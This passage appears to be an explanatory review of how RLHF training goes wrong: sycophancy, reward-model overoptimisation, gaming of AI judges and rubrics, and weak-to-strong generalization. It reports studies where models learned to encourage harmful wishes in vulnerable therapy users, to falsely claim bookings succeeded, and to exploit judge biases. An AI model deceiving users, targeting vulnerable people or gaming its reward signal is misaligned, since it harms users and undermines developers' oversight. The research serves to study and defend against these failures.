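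When all the users' feedback rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.

In the most important experiment, most therapy users responded well to honest advice, but some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

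Average rater competence is a poor guide to what a model will learn if the errors are concentrated in a group that the model can recognise. In the worked example above, 98% of the feedback was good, which would have been more than enough to teach the right behaviour if the errors had been spread evenly across users. But the reward depends on the prompt, and the prompts contained clues about the user. For prompts from easily influenced users, all the feedback favoured the wrong behaviour.

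Standard safety measures only partly worked. Adding existing safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

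No real people took part, and the background descriptions in the main experiment made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the exact clue did not matter, but someone who is easily influenced may not give such a clear sign in a real conversation. They also accept that the feedback in the harmful-advice setting was unrealistic. The study shows what this kind of training can produce, but provides little evidence of how often it happens in deployed products.

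Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge a given answer. It can therefore only learn tactics that work on raters on average. This protection weakens when raters write the conversation themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

### How preference data favour agreement

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, is a milder problem. It only requires people to prefer agreement somewhat more often than they should, so it can arise even when users aren't vulnerable.

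In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers. As the researchers selected more strongly for answers that scored well on the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

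A preference for agreement can be correct, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

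Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example with valid factual claims. The datasets differed more where it was inappropriate. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters preferred the more agreeable answers by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly preferred the less agreeable ones in Community Alignment. So human feedback doesn't always favour flattery, and who the raters are and how they are asked seem to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding even appropriate agreement may teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. If most users in the data are right, raters who make no mistakes could still produce a model that agrees too readily with users who are wrong.

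AI judges can introduce the same bias. The researchers searched a large catalogue for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them. When the values were picked at random, emphasising some raised agreement and emphasising others lowered it.

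Some sycophancy appears before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model (one with no post-training) shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Giving way after a user objects, however, mostly appeared after post-training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models follow the outside source more often. Some apparent flattery may therefore be a general tendency to rely on whatever is in the prompt, which preference training can strengthen or weaken.

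### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it gets stronger. Consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't. In the notation used earlier, fully optimised training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov( A, exp( r / β ) ) / Z

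The covariance is over the reference model's answers, and Z is the same positive number as in the formula for the best policy. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp( r / β ) than correcting ones. If training is gentle (large β), this is approximately a comparison of the two groups' average rewards. If training is strong (small β), a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections. The change is close to zero if the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that almost always corrects a given error has some protection against learning to agree with it.

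If the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction is positive. This average depends on how strongly raters prefer each answer as well as how often they favour agreement. Suppose they favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and correction by 90 to 10 in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute log-odds of 0.2 each and the tenth contributes −2.2, so the total is about −0.4 and correction gets the higher average reward. A few clear judgements by raters who recognise an error can therefore outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

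Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they instructed models to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The percentages may differ for answers written without instructions to agree or correct. Still, on most prompts, optimising for these reward models' scores would have made the answers more truthful.

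The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false, so applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia with an answer key, but for a disputed legal claim or a patient's theory about their symptoms, it takes the expertise that the raters lacked.

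Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a real test.

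### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up in a chatbot usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI used such ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

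The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the use of feedback and how recent the data were. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments isolating each change's effect. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

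The checks before release had the same bias as the training. In A/B tests, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. A larger A/B test would probably have made the company more confident in the same mistake, since it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version.

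OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch. It also committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good, so the doubts of a few testers can now hold back a model that most users like.

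## How a reward model can be gamed

A reward model only predicts raters' choices, and some of its predictions are wrong. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means exploiting these errors to raise an answer's score without improving the answer. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for the score, so gaming can happen without the policy intending it.

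A reward model can be gamed even if its raters never make a mistake. Suppose such raters compare 30,000 pairs of answers. Longer answers usually win because they tend to contain more useful information, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then learns to pad its answers with repetition until they are three times as long as any the raters saw. Any of the raters would reject these answers, but only the reward model scores them.

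| | Reward model agrees with the rater | Reward model disagrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers the better answer | Training improves the answers | Reward gaming: the score rises for answers the rater would reject |
| Rater prefers the worse answer | Misleading the rater: the score rises for answers that fool people | Unpredictable: the two errors may cancel or add up |

When raters favour flattery, an accurate reward model passes their mistake on to the policy, and more competent raters would help. When the raters are right but the reward model predicts their preferences wrongly, developers need a better reward model, more comparisons or less optimisation. When both are wrong, the outcome depends on how many answers are possible. If there are only two, a reward model that ranks them the opposite way from a mistaken rater happens to favour the better one, but if there are thousands,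 it may favour one that is worse than either of those two.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimise a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The labels were correct by definition, so any decline in the gold score had to come from the proxy.

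They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters alone, but its selected answers follow a different distribution from the reference model's, with a KL divergence of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero at the start. The gold score R then followed

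best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. True reward rises faster at first when a is larger, and overoptimisation sets in sooner when b is larger. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.3. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.76. True reward peaks at 0.83, when d is 1.67 and n is about 43. It falls to 0.66 at n = 1,000 and 0.16 at n = 60,000, although the proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

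They suggest two reasons for the shape of the curve. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, choosing high scores partly selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, the share of an increase in proxy score that is real is

Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(noise) )

When the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. This error slows progress but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in true reward mainly to answers that lie outside the reward model's training data. A rule such as "longer is better" may work well on the answers raters compared but fail on much longer ones.

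Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, though only these two sizes were tested. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

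### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it works can depend on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A reward model's score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Enormous errors are rare in that case, but not rare enough for the KL penalty to prevent the policy from exploiting them.

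Suppose the reward model scores an answer too high by more than t with probability 1/t² when the answer comes from the reference model. A new policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and gives answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. Those errors average about 2,000, so the policy's average score rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Another policy gives answers with errors above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers. Its average score also rises by about 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. By making the errors larger and rarer, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL penalty. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their average true value hardly changes.

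If the probability were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, either version of this strategy would raise the average score by only about 10, at a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They accept that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

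Heavy tails may not be a problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Developers can also rule out failures caused by heavy tails by capping the reward. Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur with light tails or a capped reward, because errors can still depend on what kind of answer the policy gives.

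### What current reward models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature was exaggerated and the rest stayed roughly the same. For each feature, they compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

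The reward models preferred jargon-filled and vague answers far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They also strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The preference for lists therefore seems to be mostly a human one that the reward models learned accurately, whether or not lists make answers better. A policy has more room to game the reward with jargon and vagueness, because it can earn reward for answers that people would not choose.

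Small imbalances in the training data may explain part of this. In a sample of the comparisons used to train these reward models, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that a few examples can create a strong bias. The researchers added pairs of identically worded answers in which the one in bold was falsely labelled as better. These made up only 0.7% of the training pairs, yet the resulting reward model favoured bold text 89.0% of the time. False labels favouring lists, in 1.4% of pairs, produced a 92.5% preference for lists. When the wording is identical, only the formatting can explain the label, so a few such pairs can teach the bias.

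Length is the best-known bias, and developers have worked hard to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they had succeeded by giving five reward models a choice between a wrong and a right solution to a school maths problem. The right solution was either about as long as the wrong one, at around 170 words, or expanded to almost 480. A reward model that ignored length would pick the right solution equally often in both cases.

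| Reward model | Picks the short right answer | Picks the long right answer | Picks the long right answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and its apparent success with long solutions came from a preference for length. The four newer models, trained on data chosen to discourage padding, had the opposite bias and often scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. A policy trained against one of these newer models could gain reward by leaving out explanation that a reader needs.

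Fein and colleagues also found that reward models responded to familiar phrasing. They measured how likely each answer was under one language model relative to a panel of others, and checked whether this predicted the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models' styles. At that strength, style accounts for roughly 4–16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. A policy could exploit this on almost any prompt, because every answer has a style. The reward models were also sensitive to the order in which a question listed the possible answers, and they gave higher rewards to answers that sounded confident.

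### Gaming language models and rubrics

A language model acting as a judge can read instructions and explain its verdict, but a policy can still game it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a known solution, and found that superficial patterns could make them accept answers that deserved no credit. Asking the judges to reason before deciding did not reliably help, but training them on additional examples of such patterns substantially reduced the problem. Judges can also have different biases from people. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models acting as judges favoured flattering rewrites about 75–85% of the time, while people favoured them about half the time.

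An optimiser can find such weaknesses without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve a judge's scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms, so the system made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The passage raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations. The developers had also adjusted the judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A judge tuned on a small sample can therefore look much more reliable than it is.

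*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of 14 families of exploit. Rare exploits can still spread because many algorithms generate a group of answers to the same prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If one of eight answers to a hard question fools the judge and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, its adjusted reward is about 2.6. If seven of eight answers to an easy question succeed, each success gets only about 0.4. A successful exploit on a hard question can therefore have about seven times as much influence on training as a correct answer to an easy one.

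Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to study when gaming begins (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Because they knew what the policy might exploit, they could identify when its reward began to diverge from the quality of its answers. They also separated how easily a policy discovers a bias from how much it gains by exploiting it.

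Rubrics divide a judgement into smaller questions, which makes errors easier to locate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One of two judges scored its answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies later scored them against the same rubrics. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%.

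The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weaker judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often: it gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that was not what the criterion required. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

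A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it compared them without rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

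The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as particular facts and disclaimers. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or to things an answer should avoid. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading. A policy can therefore earn most of the points by adding material, including false material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this. The panel, though stronger than the training judges, may also miss some of the same errors.

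### How well the defences work

Reward gaming gets worse with more optimisation, so anything that slows training can look like a defence. *Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 paper about hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, tries to rule this out by tracking both the score on the full training rubric and a stronger judge's score on other questions. A real defence should improve the stronger judge's score, and do more than keep the training score low.

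Ensembles combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining their scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. The two cautious methods eliminated any visible overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, but averaging did not when the training labels contained 25% noise. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single model with three output layers reached a similar gold score to three separate models while using fewer computing resources.

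These experiments used a gold model in place of people. Ensembles also can't detect a mistake that all their members share. If three reward models all give extra points for bold text, even the lowest of their scores is too high. *SteerRM* (2026) found that different reward models represent formatting in similar ways in their early layers, so a correction for one often works on another. This makes formatting bias easier to correct, but it also suggests that ensembles may offer little protection against it.

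Early stopping limits the damage by ending training near the peak. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.3, stopping at n = 43 gives a true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.66 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Early stopping can't raise the peak, and developers have to find it without a gold score.

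Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal for when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and check how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the rubric makes less difference. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weaker judges, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no warning. But the panel also used the rubrics, so the signal can show when the policy stops getting better at meeting them, but not whether the rubrics leave something out.

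A stronger judge also helps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality, judged without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with the weaker training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The stronger judge therefore prevented most of the damage, but it did not improve the answers overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

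Fresh labels address the gap more directly, because raters can judge the new kinds of answer that the policy has learned to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided training into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model for each one. The formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d (a − b ln d + b ln k)

Collecting labels in four rounds instead of one would therefore add about 1.4 × b × d to the true reward. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. The formula must also fail when k is very large, and new rounds do not reduce the part of the gap caused by random noise.

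Collecting more labels on the original model's answers is less effective. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in average true reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. Once K reaches about ln(pM), raising it further brings little benefit and risks overoptimisation. Developers can use this rule to set the limit, although p is hard to know in practice.

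Aouad and colleagues then used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range, and another tenfold increase in M would add about 9%. A formula using ln M fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. The experiments did not cover labels collected on a policy's new answers, which could help more.

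Fein and colleagues tried to correct length bias, a known weakness of reward models. They compared a model's internal activity for short and long right answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed it. The bias fell sharply in three of the four newer models but changed little in Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on a general test, RewardBench 2, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

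The method also failed to correct sycophancy. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the models less likely to favour users' correct suggestions or causing other problems.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the answer that exaggerated a feature, such as length or jargon, was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points, because the retrained models penalised these features more than people did.

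Correcting one bias can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters and penalized it for every token it wrote. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused no such decline. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so developers who relied on it would have concluded that the correction had worked.

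Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether the correction worked. They construct cases with identical test results in which the correction succeeds, shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, depending on the model that developers then train. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring the policy's accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy, although this can detect new biases only in the features developers choose to measure.

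## Whether weak judgement can draw out stronger knowledge

A rater who doesn't know the answer to a question may still help train a model to answer it correctly. The worked odds example, in which mistaken raters turned a mostly right model into a mostly wrong one, treated each question separately, but models generalise across questions. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about drug doses and choose the correct dose in 800 of them. A model that learnt little pharmacology in pretraining can only learn what kind of answer raters like. One that learnt a lot might pick up a simpler pattern, that the correct dose usually wins, and give correct doses even in the 200 cases where the raters were wrong.

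*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that models can surpass their supervisors. Its reasoning is that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Human feedback then only has to draw out this existing ability, without teaching the model anything about code.

### Telling elicitation from new knowledge

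To tell elicitation from new knowledge, researchers can compare a model's pass@k before and after training. This is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. If training raises its first-attempt success rate to 60%, the training has mostly elicited an ability the model already had. If the correct answer never appeared in the earlier samples and now appears regularly, the training has probably added a new ability.

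Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 94% of the time, so the test needs questions that are hard to guess, or someone must check the reasoning too. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the answer, so the number of attempts has to stay realistic. Better prompting can also reveal knowledge that repeated sampling misses. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on those tasks was probably eliciting knowledge more than adding it.

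The test also requires someone who can recognise a correct answer. This is easy for school maths, but nobody can do it for questions beyond everyone's competence, so researchers use stand-ins.

### Small models in place of raters

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human rater with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success is

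performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

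| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
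| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, which added 10–20 percentage points |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, although they were trained to imitate the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to preference-based fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues conclude that, without new methods, RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. They could not explain why reward modelling was so much harder than the language benchmarks.

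In the reward-modelling task, the correct answer was whichever reply a human labeller had preferred. The low figure therefore means that students recovered little of human preferences from a small model's imitation of them, which is different from failing to recover facts. The experiment also stopped before reinforcement learning, where a policy trained against one of these reward models could have exploited its flaws and made the outcome worse.

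The most successful remedy on the language benchmarks let the student overrule its supervisor. In place of the supervisor's label, the student trained towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student leans towards true, and α, the weight on the student's answer, is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training pushes the student further towards its own view. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, the method used the fact that half the statements in each dataset were true, and a developer may not know that proportion for real questions. It also reinforces the student's confident mistakes along with its knowledge.

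### Which mistakes a student copies

For questions with two possible answers, simple counting shows when a student can beat its supervisor:

student's accuracy = supervisor's accuracy + d (2a − 1)

Here d is the share of questions on which the student and supervisor disagree, and a is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student disagrees on 20% of questions and is right in 80% of those cases, the student's accuracy is 82%. If the student never disagreed, its accuracy would stay at 70%. For numerical predictions, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns against training the strong model for so long that it overfits the weak labels.

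With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learnt the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language benchmarks, but identifying the peak requires the correct labels.

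The student therefore does well if it can represent the truth more easily than the pattern of its supervisor's mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly describes the process as drawing out features that are latent in the strong model. Burns and colleagues examined this condition by keeping the number of mistakes the same and changing their type. They trained simple classifiers on a larger model's internal representation of science questions. When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, the student could reproduce every mistake and barely improved on the supervisor. When the same number of mistakes fell at random, the student did much better than the supervisor. When the researchers added random mistakes to the reproducible ones, the student filtered out the random ones but learnt the systematic ones, so it ended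 up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random mistakes were added.

They then made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match every label by repeating the verdict. On average, it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Rewarding its confidence raised the average to only about 5%, with wide variation between tasks, compared with about 80% without the added verdicts.

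A misconception that raters share could have the same effect. Pretraining text contains both the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains and neuroscientists' denials of it, so a model can learn to predict both what most people would say and what is true. If raters hold a few such misconceptions, favoring true answers would match most of their choices, but favoring popular answers would match all of them. More comparisons from the same raters would then add evidence for favoring popular answers over true ones.

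Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments understate this danger. Their large models had not trained to predict small models' errors, whereas every language model trains on vast amounts of human writing. They add that the pretraining text probably contained the answers to many of their benchmark questions, or something close to them. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

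### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can avoid many rater mistakes by asking only questions that raters can judge, and hoping that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science, maths and general-knowledge questions. They compared three versions of a model on the hard questions: one with easy training examples, one with hard examples and one with none. Their measure is

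supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions. Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of hard ones. In one case, a model whose prompt contained ten third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as one whose prompt contained ten college problems.

Ten school questions can show a model that it should answer correctly and in what format, but they can't teach it college science. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out what a model already knows, however difficult the material. They also point out that easy examples may be the better choice when experts often mislabel hard ones. On some physics problems, people who have or are studying for a doctorate are wrong up to 40% of the time. The share of hard examples' benefit that easy examples recover is a poor guide to how well the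 model does overall, though. If hard examples raise accuracy by only two percentage points, easy examples that recover 70% of that benefit raise it by 1.4 points.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to reward models, which brings it closer to preference training. They trained reward models on solutions to the three easier of five levels of competition maths problems, then used them to score attempts at all five. Using the scores to choose among many attempts clearly improved results on the two harder levels. Reinforcement learning guided by the scores could also produce a better model than training on solutions or final answers from every level.

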